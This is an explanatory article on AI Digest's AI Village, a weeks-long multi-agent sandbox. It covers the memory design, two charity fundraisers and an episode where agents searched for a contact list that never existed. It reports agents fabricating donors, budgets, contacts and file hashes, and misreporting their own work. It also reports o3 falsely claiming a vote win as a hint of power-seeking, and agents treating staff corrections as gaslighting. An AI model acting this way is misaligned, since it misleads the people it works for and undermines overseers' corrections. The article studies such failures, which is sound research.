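# Weeks-long multi-agent sandboxes with lasting real-world effects

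## What a weeks-long agent sandbox is and how the AI Village runs

A weeks-long agent sandbox is an experiment in which several AI agents pursue open-ended goals for weeks through real accounts on the open internet, and nobody resets the world between attempts. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses one action with a tool such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, receives the result and chooses the next action. The main example is the AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest has run in public since April 2025. Its agents share a group chat, and each works on its own computer. They have collected donations, held an event in a San Francisco park, sold merchandise and written to many strangers.

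Four features define the format, and each changes what a mistake can lead to. There are several agents, so one can build on another's error. They run for weeks, so the record of events grows too long for a model to read at once, and each agent has to rely on its own notes about the past. They use real accounts, so their actions can affect real people. The environment is not reset, so a delivered email, a suspended account or a published page is a persistent effect that remains as the agents continue working.

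Benchmarks usually avoid all of this on purpose. Their designers fix a task, score the answer and restore the same starting state for each attempt, so they can run a model a hundred times and report a rate. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (AI Digest, February 2026), Shoshannah Tekofsky explains that the organisation wanted something else because a benchmark can show whether a model solves a coding problem, but not what happens when someone gives it a computer and asks it to raise money for charity. She calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often.

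Simulated societies such as Emergence World and TerraLingua also run many agents for a long time, but what the agents do changes only the simulation. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich's 2026 account of the Village as an outside observer, describes TerraLingua as a simulated world where agents navigated, gathered resources and could leave written artifacts for others. Its researchers could change one condition and compare the results. When they encouraged the agents to be more creative, the agents made more artifacts for a while, but the society became less stable because they put less effort into navigating and gathering. AI Digest has also occasionally rerun a goal with a change, though it cannot return the donors, websites and inboxes to their earlier state. Tekofsky reports that in one rerun of a gaming contest, agents who could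 not share information in the chat stuck with the first game they found.

### Origin

According to *Season recap of the Village* (2025), AI Digest's report on the first 30 days, the idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario AI 2027. He proposed giving each of 100 agents a computer, letting them pursue their own goals in their own ways, and streaming the process. AI Digest described its own, smaller version as a test drive of the format. Four agents ran for about two hours a day with one shared goal, to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI.

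The run began on 2 April 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the public release of its records. Adam Binksmith, AI Digest's founder, announced it a week later. In *Introducing the AI Village*, he wondered what would happen with conflicting goals or a secret saboteur, ideas the team kept in mind for later. Early posts also use the name Agent Village.

Kokotajlo then donated $100,000 in mid-2025. He regarded the project as a qualitative benchmark, according to an interview with Binksmith from the same time, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. The Village resembles a benchmark more in its purpose than in its method. The team told readers of the season recap that it runs a single canonical Village, instead of many repeated experiments, because it wants outsiders to be able to follow what current systems do. The Village is easy to follow as a result, but it is hard to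 generalise from a single run.

### The loop, one action at a time

A language model on its own takes in text and images and outputs text. Everything else comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and turn order. In June 2026, Binksmith described the AI Village's current design in *How the AI Village works*.

Each turn starts with a prompt. AI Digest writes the first part, which describes the agent's situation and tools and repeats the current goal. Next is the agent's memory file, which the agent wrote in earlier sessions. The prompt ends with recent events: new messages in the group chat, the agent's latest actions on its computer, and the chain of thought it produced before each action. Viewers can read the chain of thought on the Village website, in whole or in summary.

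The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, for example to click at certain coordinates, type a line of text or send a message to the chat. The Village server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. This cycle repeats until the working day ends. The model itself retains nothing between turns, so an earlier action affects the next one only if it appears in the prompt or left a trace on the computer or the web that the agent happens to look at.

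A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the prompt cannot keep growing. After 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to use a consolidation tool. The agent writes down everything it should keep from the current session, the scaffold adds this entry to the end of the memory file, and a new session begins with the longer file but without the old events. Weeks of entries would also fill the window, so the agent must rewrite the whole file in a shorter form once it passes a set length. AI Digest urges agents to preserve as much as they can when they do this and rejects drastically short rewrites. The file carries over from one goal to the next, so an agent can be working from notes many months old.

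The earliest episodes used a different memory design from the consolidation every 40 actions. In mid-2025, as Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution, an agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer session, and it condensed the text when it got too long. In both designs, the agent decides what to keep for its later sessions. The team chose this to impose as little structure as possible, so that a better model could make better notes.

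### What happens to an invented fact

An example shows what the memory keeps. Suppose an agent is planning a reading in a public library and needs to know how many people the hall holds. The library's web page won't load, so the agent reasons that a branch of this size probably seats about 80, plans to check later, and types 80 into a planning sheet. The guess is harmless so far because the prompt still contains the failed page, the word "probably" and the plan to check.

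About 20 actions later, the agent consolidates its memory, writing that the hall seats 80 and that the planning sheet is up to date. The next session begins without the screenshot or the reasoning, so the agent's guess about capacity now looks the same as the facts it looked up. When a second agent asks about the venue in the chat, the first one answers 80, and the second copies the number into its own memory file. A week later, the first agent's file has grown too long, and the agent shortens the entry to "Venue: library, capacity 80". It then emails a caterer to order food for 80 people. Correcting the memory file later won't cancel that order.

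The agent may still correct its mistake if it reopens the library's page for some other reason or if another agent objects. It can also use a search tool, which has a second model read the full chat transcript for a given range of dates and answer the agent's question. In this example, the search would probably make things worse. The agent expressed its doubt only in its reasoning at its computer but stated plainly in the chat that the hall seats 80, so the search would return its own claim as if it were confirmation.

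Kozobarich observed both kinds of loss in the Village. Sometimes an agent leaves something out of its notes, then repeats the work or drops it altogether. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. In the other kind, the notes keep a conclusion but lose how the agent reached it, which is harder to spot because the note still reads as settled. Claude Opus 4.5 described this in the Village: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Kozobarich found that within a session, agents often notice a mismatch and go back to their action logs. After several summaries, they have only the conclusion to consult.

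Each time the agent condenses its memory, an unmarked guess becomes harder to recognise as a guess. A careful agent could prevent this by writing "80, unverified" and keeping those words through every rewrite, and Binksmith noted in the 2025 interview that rewriting is also a chance to correct false entries. But the effect of unmarked guesses can build up over weeks, as it did for an agent whose notes about a broken computer influenced how it interpreted each new misclick. This is one form of path dependence: what an agent's earlier run has left in its memory and in the world shapes what it does next, so two copies of the same model could end up behaving quite differently.

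Agents have tried to work around the problem by leaving handoff notes, onboarding guides and documents of lessons learned in their Google and GitHub accounts. Kozobarich reports that they rarely open these documents and later rediscover the same lessons. She compares this with TerraLingua, where information became more stable across agents only when they read and reworked one another's artifacts. Agents in the Village also rarely use the history search, since an agent has to suspect that it is missing something before it will search.

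### Tools and accounts

Each agent has its own Linux machine and can install any software on it. AI Digest gives each new agent a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail and lets the agent sign in to many other websites. Some agents have used this account to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service that prints and ships merchandise. Agents can also store code in a GitHub account and use a shared access token to publish websites with databases. Most persistent effects come from these accounts. AI Digest now requires agents to get staff approval before contacting strangers because earlier outreach went badly.

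The agents do not all have the same tools and instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works through a command line, sends email with a script and sometimes asks other agents to click things for it. In 2025, models other than the Claudes could call a helper that returned the exact position of a button, because they kept clicking in the wrong place. Gemini models get a few extra lines of instructions to prevent mistakes they used to repeat. Binksmith considers these differences minor, and they probably are for comparisons of general behaviour, but they matter more for claims that one model is clumsier than another.

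Another concern is that a poor scaffold could make good models look bad. To test this, AI Digest added a second Claude Opus 4.5 running in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over four months, the team noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents. This was an informal comparison of a single pair, but the team would probably have noticed a large handicap in that time. Binksmith concedes that a scaffold built for one particular task could still do better.

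### Goals, viewers and staff

Each goal arrives as a message in the chat, and the prompt repeats it until the goal ends. By Tekofsky's count, AI Digest set 16 goals in 2025, each lasting one to four weeks and between 20 and 80 hours of running time. By mid-2026 a new goal usually came every Monday. After the charity goal, AI Digest's public timeline for 2025 includes a story to celebrate with 100 people in person, competing merchandise shops, a self-designed benchmark, a week of computer games, debates, an experiment on human subjects, a week of mutual "therapy", and an attempt to reduce global poverty. Between goals the agents had holidays, when they could do as they pleased. In most goals the agents cooperate or work in parallel, and in a few they compete.

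During the first months, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Viewers helped stuck agents get moving again, but they also sent agents on errands. One agent watched cat videos at a visitor's request, and another gave maths lessons in Spanish. AI Digest closed the chat to the public in mid-2025 to see which strategies the agents came up with themselves. The exact date is uncertain. Tekofsky places the change midway through the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June and was over by mid-July, while Binksmith describes the chat as open from April to August. The discrepancy matters mainly for interpreting results from around that time. The agents achieved their spring 2025 successes jointly with human helpers, but mostly worked without them on those of the autumn. People could still email the agents after the chat closed, and the agents could read the web.

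Staff try not to intervene much. In June 2026, Binksmith said they typically sent the opening message and perhaps one to four more in a week of 20 running hours. They step in when the software breaks or when an agent is understandably confused about its environment, for example because nobody explained a tool. If the agents drift far from the goal, staff sometimes redirect them and sometimes wait to see what happens. All of these messages are visible in the chat.

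An early attempt to steer the agents by message shows how little control this can give. The agents kept writing Google Docs and then struggling to share them, when they could have typed into the chat. Binksmith told them this, and they agreed to ban Google Docs. They then began writing documents in LibreOffice on their own machines, where no other agent could open them.

The number of messages also understates the staff's influence, because AI Digest changes the prompt and the tools. For example, it added an automatic nudge for idle agents after Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then stopping early. By August 2026, every prompt included a helpdesk address for contacting the team, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, the Village team's post comparing its agents with those in an OpenAI security incident.

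Agents seldom leave the Village, though in April 2025 AI Digest was still swapping models to keep the number at four. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o, which kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, and o3 replaced its predecessor, o1. Later the team mostly added new agents and kept the older ones. It retires an agent when the developer shuts down the model, when the agent cannot operate the scaffold, or when it persistently disrupts the others. Grok 4 left in October 2025 because it could not manage the format for calling tools. The team removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months. A retired agent can come back with its memory file intact.

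Under this policy, the newest models work beside much older ones. By June 2026, AI Digest usually divided the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and the best open-source model, and the other for the remaining agents. This limits how much weaker agents can distract stronger ones, but it also made social conditions slightly different for agents in 2026 than for those in 2025.

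### Growth and the public record

The Village has grown in both agents and hours, so descriptions of its size go out of date quickly. On 16 June 2026, Binksmith reported over 15 agents working four hours each weekday. A copy of the same account in the AI Village newsletter, from late July, gives a working day of eight hours, from 9 am to 5 pm Pacific time. In August, Kozobarich counted 27 agents, also working eight hours a day.

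| Date | Agents | Hours per weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | about 2 | *Season recap of the Village* |
| From 18 July 2025 | 7 | 3 | AI Digest; Tekofsky |
| From 22 October 2025 | 10 | 4 | AI Digest; Tekofsky |
| February 2026 | 11 | 4 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27, and 11 in a side Village | 8 in the main Village | Kozobarich; *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* |

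The side Village is open to humans, so AI Digest now runs two conditions at the same time, whereas in 2025 it ran them one after the other. As the project has grown, the monthly cost of models and infrastructure has risen from about $3,700 in the first season to roughly $10,000 in June 2026.

The AI Village produces more activity than a small team can read. AI Digest opened the full record to researchers through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, on 16 June 2026 (the date in the AI Village newsletter's archive). By late July the record held about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use, with screenshots. Applicants describe what they intend to do and agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify the people in it.

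With the release, researchers can check an agent's account of an event against its actual clicks. AI Digest warns that agents, especially older models, misreport what happened, and advises researchers to treat their narration as unverified. The scaffold's code is not public, and the export leaves out the exact prompts, though a changelog lists changes to prompts, tools and memory by date. Anyone arguing that agents became more honest or more cautious over the year has to rule out those changes as the cause.

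Language models also wrote the daily summaries in the dataset, but they had no access to what happened in the computer sessions, so AI Digest recommends the summaries only as a secondary source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the goal summaries on the public timeline, which carry a similar warning. In one small slip, it wrote that about 25 people attended the event in the San Francisco park, while Tekofsky reports 23.

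## The same charity goal in 2025 and 2026

AI Digest has twice asked its agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could, starting on 2 April 2025 and again on 2 April 2026. The first team raised $1,984, and the second, which had much more capable models, raised $510. Much besides the models changed in that year, so the two totals are not a clean before-and-after test of AI models on a real task.

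### The 2025 campaign

On their first day, the four original agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children. They relied on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which they read as putting the cost of saving a life at about $3,500, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a JustGiving page with that amount as its target. Claude Sonnet explained to visitors in *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* that the agents opened a second page because some supporters in the European Union could not donate across borders.

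Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the public outreach. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that it ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent out a press release and wrote a post for the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good. AI Digest reports in its summary of the goal that the tweets that got the best response were a parody in which a mosquito company's executives panic about malaria prevention.

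The other agents mostly got stuck before they reached an audience. o1 tried to build up enough standing on Reddit to post appeals, but Reddit suspended it as a bot. AI Digest's *o1* recounts that the agent also spent six days trying to email a press release with a PDF attached, and Gmail kept treating its subject line as part of the recipient's address. When staff asked about its plans for major donors, o1 invented three philanthropists and a family foundation, then said it was not at liberty to confirm who they were. GPT-4.1 wrote false reports about what the other agents were doing until staff asked it to pause. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an address for a thank-you email to donors and needed a human to explain why debugging would not help.

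o1 left in mid-April with a total of $400 in its memory file, so if that note was current, about four-fifths of the money came in during the last three and a half weeks. The file also mentions someone called ConvincingLark, who had proposed matching donations at 200%, up to $60. On the last day, 9 May, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still emailing another supporter about an offer of one unit of the cryptocurrency Solana. By then the agents could not use either of their Twitter accounts or open most of one another's documents.

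The agents' final appeal on the EA Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, reports that they raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine supporters for the Malaria Consortium, or 28% of the $7,000 target in total. JustGiving lists $502.26 for the Malaria Consortium, so the agents' figure for that charity is 74 cents too high.

### The 2026 campaign

AI Digest tried to make the second run comparable to the first. *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) includes the opening message, which limited the goal to one chat room because the 2025 Village had only four agents. The new four were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other agents stayed in the other room with a role-playing game. Some of the campaign's posts refer to a team of 12, apparently the whole Village. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an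 open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined only in the last week. The two teams also had similar amounts of time. The first had about 60 hours, and the second would have had about 68 over 17 weekdays of four hours each.

The opening message also recommended a charity that many people would recognise, and the agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Opus 4.6 opened a page on the donation platform Every.org with a target of $5,000. The team then produced far more than its predecessor had: a 29-page campaign site, YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, and guides to employer donation matching. In *New YouTube Video*, posted on the software developer site DEV, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered code reviews in exchange for donations (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026).

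The agents had a harder time getting people to look at all this. In the first week, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) posted an appeal in the comments of the EA Forum, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) then posted updates on the total. Readers downvoted the updates. Someone replied that the comments might be spam and that the agents had not explained what MSF had to do with effective altruism. The blogging site Hashnode deleted another of Gemini's posts.

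Staff also told the agents not to contact people who had not asked to be contacted, or to post on websites that had not invited them. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that Gemini dropped a plan to post on IndieHackers, a site for entrepreneurs. On 14 April, AI Digest added a tool for requesting permission, but a bug lost the first day's requests. After the fix, the agents still had to wait while staff reviewed each plan.

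So the agents advertised to other AI agents. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers. Gemini asked fellow agents to tell their humans to donate. It blamed the new outreach rule for this change of audience, while Tekofsky points to the week before the fundraiser, which the agents had spent talking with agents outside the Village. Both explanations are plausible, because the agents carried their notes from that week into the new goal. The approach wasn't completely useless. *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026) lists a joint donation on the Every.org page from a man named Evan and his own Claude Opus 4.6, who mention their earlier contact with the Village.

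During the same episode, Gemini noticed that the agents on these sites were talking to themselves in circles, and its memory file sensibly included a list of threads to avoid. When Gemini condensed the file, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

A larger error affected the campaign itself when the agents saw $232 on one agent's page and took it for the 2025 total. Donations reached $65 on the second day, $205 from five donors after a week, and $235 on 10 April, which was then the deadline. In *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, gemini-3-1-pro announced that the team had beaten the previous year's result. The agents could have found the correct total in AI Digest's public recap, which has "Agents raise $2,000" in its title. Staff corrected them on 14 April, and Gemini rewrote its announcement as *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*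 (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). Before the correction, the agents had celebrated and set small stretch goals with only about an eighth of the 2025 total raised.

The campaign continued past its first deadline, stalled at $360 from 15 donors, and closed on 24 April with $510 from 17. The Every.org page shows $505. The agents also accepted donations through MSF's own fundraising site, which may account for the other $5.

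### Proving the campaign to donors

The agents put much of their effort into showing that the fundraiser was genuine. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro said that trust was a bigger hurdle than writing code and that the team developed a procedure to address it. Donors paid through Every.org or MSF, so no money passed through an agent. The agents published the current total in a machine-readable file and linked to live data from both donation platforms so anyone could compare the numbers. They also kept verification logs and opened public discussions on GitHub.

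They also repeated the same figures on GitHub, DEV, X and several sites for agents. An outside commenter, traverse, had suggested that people trust a campaign more when they come across it independently in different places. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* calls this the "triangulation effect" and adopts it as a strategy.

Keeping the money away from the agents protected donors, and the live data made it easy to catch a false total. Repeating the file across sites was much weaker evidence because the same team had copied it to each one, so a donor who saw it five times still had only one source. The Every.org page already showed the charity and the amount raised. JustGiving had given donors the same assurance in 2025, when the agents raised nearly four times as much without these extra steps.

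The procedure also did not catch the campaign's errors. It covered the amount raised, which the platforms recorded anyway, but not the claims about the $232 record or the team of 12. *We hit $205 raised!* describes the fundraiser as the agents' first major project, although the Village had begun a year earlier. A human supporter called Minuteandone had to point out that a thank-you letter generator on the site was misleading, because the agents did not write the letters and nobody personalised them.

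Claude Opus 4.7 went further in checking its claims. It wrote 33 posts, largely about verification and identity, and several of them retracted earlier claims. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes how it "corrected" a comment that it thought it had invented, then found the comment on the second page of a list. Its willingness to publish corrections is a clear improvement on o1's imaginary donors. But corrections can also be wrong, and the audience for these posts was mostly other agents.

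There is little sign that any of this brought in money. Messages on the Every.org page are mostly affectionate. One donor told the agents "You guys are precious!!" and another wrote "Anything that thinks is my brother." Donors seem to have given because they liked the agents or found the experiment interesting, which suggests that sympathy mattered more than the verification files.

### Why the stronger models raised less

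| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign dates | 2 April to 9 May (38 days) | 2 to 24 April (23 days) |
| Running time | about 60 hours | about 68 hours |
| Agents at once | 4 | 4, then 6 in the last days |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Group chat | open to viewers | agents and staff only |
| Contacting strangers | no approval system | staff approval required |
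| Amount raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | about $76 | $30 |

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited enough to follow along, and that viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She doesn't break down where donors came from, but the matching offer and the cryptocurrency offer fit her account. Viewers' requests, including Wordle, drawing games and building an Arkanoid game, took up a lot of the agents' time in 2025. Some of that time may have helped raise money, though, since a person who has just played a game with an agent has more reason to donate than a stranger who sees its press release.

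The 2026 team had less human help than the first, but it still had some, so Tekofsky goes a little too far in presenting the second run as a view of the agents' fully autonomous capabilities. Although the chat had been agent-only for months, Minuteandone suggested making a game, reported broken links and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. Staff corrected the $232 error and urged the agents to be more creative than just posting links. We don't know how much worse the team would have done without any human help.

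Novelty probably mattered as well. An AI-run fundraiser was new in 2025, but a year later many people were using agents at work. The effect on donations is hard to estimate because nobody asked the people who didn't donate. The number of supporters fell by about a third and the average donation by about 60%, so most of the gap came from smaller gifts. With so few donors, two or three generous people in 2025 could account for much of that difference. A single extra donation of $500 would have almost doubled the 2026 total.

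The outreach rule delayed the 2026 agents. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) describes the team waiting for permission to post on Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum. But the rule probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the two years, because the 2025 agents had no such rule and still got little from cold contact. Reddit suspended o1, and most of its emails were never sent. Twitter, which the agents could use in both years, is a more likely explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers there, while GPT-5.4 gained barely ten. Even so, this gap is weak evidence about the models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a chat full of curious viewers to draw on.

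The choice of charity may also have hurt the 2026 agents. GiveWell's recommendations influence effective altruists, and the 2025 agents could cite a cost per life saved to them. The 2026 agents went to the same forum with a famous charity, as staff had recommended, and met the objection that its relevance was unclear. A well-known name might have worked better with the general public, but the agents rarely reached them.

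Finally, news of the 2026 campaign had 15 fewer days to spread, even though the agents worked for slightly more hours. The two campaigns' totals were not far apart after two weeks. The 2025 team had raised about $400 by mid-April, according to a note by o1, and the 2026 team had raised $300 by 14 April. The 2025 campaign then widened its lead over the following weeks, only some of which the 2026 campaign had.

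Tekofsky says that 2025 AI was "obviously not" better at fundraising than 2026 AI, and she is right that the totals don't show otherwise. The 2026 team's websites and videos don't show that the newer models were better at fundraising either, because making campaign material is only part of the job. The two campaigns are better evidence of how the agents failed. In 2025 the agents often knew what they wanted to do but couldn't get a website to do it. The 2026 agents could build almost anything they thought of, but they spent days promoting it to agents without money and measuring themselves against a number they hadn't checked. Stronger models can therefore still waste a lot of work on a bad premise, although we can't tell from one campaign how often they will.

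### What a controlled repeat would hold fixed

A fair comparison would run the old and new models at the same time. Each team would need the same prompt, tools, charity and outreach rules, with an empty memory file and new accounts with no followers. AI Digest could randomly assign each visitor from its website and newsletter to one team's donation page, so that every team started with an equally sympathetic audience. It would also need to send some visitors to a plain donation page with no agents behind it, to measure how much they would give anyway.

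The organisers would need several teams per model, because an early stroke of luck, such as a popular tweet, can shape the rest of a campaign. They would do better to count donors and record how each one found the campaign than to compare totals, which one rich supporter could decide. To test the effect of human help, they would need to open the chat to only half of the teams. This would cost far more than running two campaigns a year apart, and it would only be possible while the developers still offered the older models.

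## A contact list that never existed and a confession that was denied

The $232 figure that misled the 2026 fundraisers was on a real page, but a year earlier the Village's agents spent about eight hours looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. All four agents came to believe the list existed. They were organising an event at the time, their second goal in the Village.

### Planning the event

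After the charity campaign, the agents chose their own next goal, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they first proposed only an interactive story and added the party when staff hinted that the story alone was a modest aim. They worked on it from 16 May to 18 June 2025, two hours each weekday, with viewers in the chat. The team was o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which wrote the story, *Resonance*. In the second week o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1 but was soon replaced by Claude Opus 4. While on the team, o4-mini announced that the story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened it. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* includes Binksmith's reply telling o4-mini to stop making things up because this would confuse viewers and the other agents.

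o3 took charge of finding a venue and invented a budget for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500, which was more than even the imaginary budget allowed. In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, only one of them from o3. When they thought of phoning the Oakland library, Claude Opus 4 realised that it couldn't make a call, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked staff to do it. o3 insisted that it had a phone and would handle the calls. On 10 June staff told the agents to drop the search and pick a public park, and o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco.

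### The search for 93 contacts

The agents now needed guests. o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and an alumni group on the messaging service Slack, neither of which existed, and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Because the name described the file as an export, anyone who found it would conclude that the contacts had gone missing.

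All four agents then spent four days searching for the missing files. o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for them. Such a hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so quoting one normally shows that somebody had the file. Although several viewers repeatedly told them that the list had never existed, the agents kept looking. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village helpdesk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and included three venue contacts, and o3 later added some local media outlets. The agents now had a real list they could open, but nobody on it had asked to hear about the event.

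The agents came to accept the list in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was following an instruction, while Claude Opus 4 treated the missing names as damage to repair. AI Digest doesn't describe a particular moment when Gemini was convinced, but says Gemini sometimes sided with the more careful Claudes and sometimes with o3. All of them recorded the list as a fact in their memory files.

Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", a habit of going along with whoever is speaking. This explains the first hours better than the following days, when agents that were simply agreeable would have agreed with the viewers too. By then, the agents' own notes and a file with the right name supported o3.

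On 13 June Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that they were wrong to believe the event's sign-up form had lost its responses, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the claim before they all recorded it. By then the story had apparently changed as the agents retold it. They gave up after the four days, probably around the time of his message. Four days of two hours each fit Tekofsky's figure of more than eight hours, about a sixth of the 48 hours the agents spent on the whole goal. The starting date is less certain, because AI Digest's day-by-day summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, places the list on 3 June, before the agents chose a park, while the recap places it afterwards.

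Meanwhile, real people had signed up for the event without the agents noticing. The agents had made several sign-up forms that the public couldn't open, and o3 kept sharing incomplete links. Two days before the event, the agents still thought nobody was coming. Then Claude Opus 4 opened the actual form and found eight sign-ups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted a request for a host, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered.

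On 18 June, 23 people came to the park. Schiavo read the story from slides, the guests voted on what should happen next, and Claude Opus 4 rewrote an incomplete slide while they waited. While the agent was trying to order cheese pizza, a nearby group of strangers offered the guests some leftover pizza. One guest later confirmed in the chat that Claude Opus 4 had not ordered it. Without that message, the agent could easily have recorded the pizza as a successful delivery.

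The event was an achievement, even though it drew less than a quarter of the intended crowd. But it provides little evidence about whether agents can recover from such errors alone, because staff ended the venue search, viewers taught the agents to paste links, and a human ran the event on site. The agents also lost time to the invented list in the last two weeks, when they could have been inviting people.

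### How placeholder data becomes believed data

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky offers "placeholder expansion" as an explanation for o3's inventions. When o3 can't find a piece of information, it makes up a plausible substitute so it can continue. When it later condenses its memory, it loses the note that the substitute was fake and treats the substitute as real.

Her team looked for this habit in agents with fresh memory files. When asked to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed an invented account name and password. When asked to make a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe. Its memory file in the Village also contained data that it had labelled "synthetic" after failing to find the real data. That label is easy to lose in a rewrite, like the word "probably" in the earlier library hall example. o3's placeholders were also unusually believable. "93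 contacts" looks like the result of a count, whereas an agent that later reads "NAME HERE" will know that something is missing.

Tekofsky reports that o3 did this often and the other agents did not, but she gives no counts. She also doesn't trace the 93 contacts to a particular placeholder, so placeholder expansion is a likely but unproven explanation of the list.

It is also unclear whether o3 ever lied on purpose. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that her team had not caught it expressing an intention to lie. She later reported that a review of 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries from all the agents found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. A summary can leave out such an intention, so the true number may be higher, but most of the false claims in the Village probably didn't begin with a plan to deceive.

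### The vote that o3 misreported

o3's inventions often favoured o3. It had taken the lead in planning the event, and viewers urged the agents to hold an election. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted for o3 to stay, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay by default. It also wrote a list of pros and cons to support its case.

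Viewers then suggested a public vote and asked o3 for the result. Without checking, o3 announced that it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. The contact list was harder to refute than the claim about the vote, because a failed search could always mean that the file was somewhere else.

Tekofsky compares this behaviour, half jokingly, to a first attempt at power-seeking. She notes that o3 also claimed to own Claude Opus 4's account on the survey site Typeform, and later put itself in charge of tracking everyone's benchmark results. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from one copy of the model with one memory file. That file also gave o3 a leader's title, and an agent that reads every day that it coordinates the team will tend to fill gaps in its knowledge with claims that suit that role.

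### A correction taken for gaslighting

Kozobarich describes a case in which agents imagined a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents concluded that the humans were gaslighting them. As evidence, they pointed to their logs, which showed only that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real.

A history of the Village by the agent Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) presents the incident as a moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". The account could be a retelling of the search for the 93 contacts, since both stories have an imaginary file, a long search and a human denial. The history also calls it the first time the agents faced such a denial, which would fit an event from their first months.

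Other details don't match. The search for the contacts lasted four days instead of one, and AI Digest reports that the agents accepted that the list had never existed. Kozobarich gives no date and doesn't mention a contact list. The history is weak evidence because its author joined the Village only on 26 January 2026, so if it was writing about 2025, it relied on what others had recorded. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* reports that the agent produced more than ten historical documents in one day for a time capsule project.

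The two may be the same episode, but the published accounts don't establish this, so it isn't safe to count them as two independent cases. A researcher with access to the AI Village dataset could probably settle the question by finding the original exchange. If they are the same, the history presents an embarrassing mistake as a story about independence, and any new agent that reads it will learn the wrong lesson about staff corrections.

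### A game with secret saboteurs

In March 2026 AI Digest gave the agents a reason to distrust one another. From 5 to 13 March they built a browser role-playing game, and each agent privately rolled a die every morning. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to sneak references to eggs into the game without getting caught. Any agent could call a meeting if three others agreed, up to four times a day. The agents then had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and vote. The agent with the most votes had to leave the project for the rest of the day, but a tie removed nobody. All the agents revealed their roles at the end of the day. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* gives the full rules.

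Twelve agents took part. With fair dice, there would be an average of two saboteurs a day and none on about one day in nine. Before any evidence, each agent had a five in six chance of being innocent.

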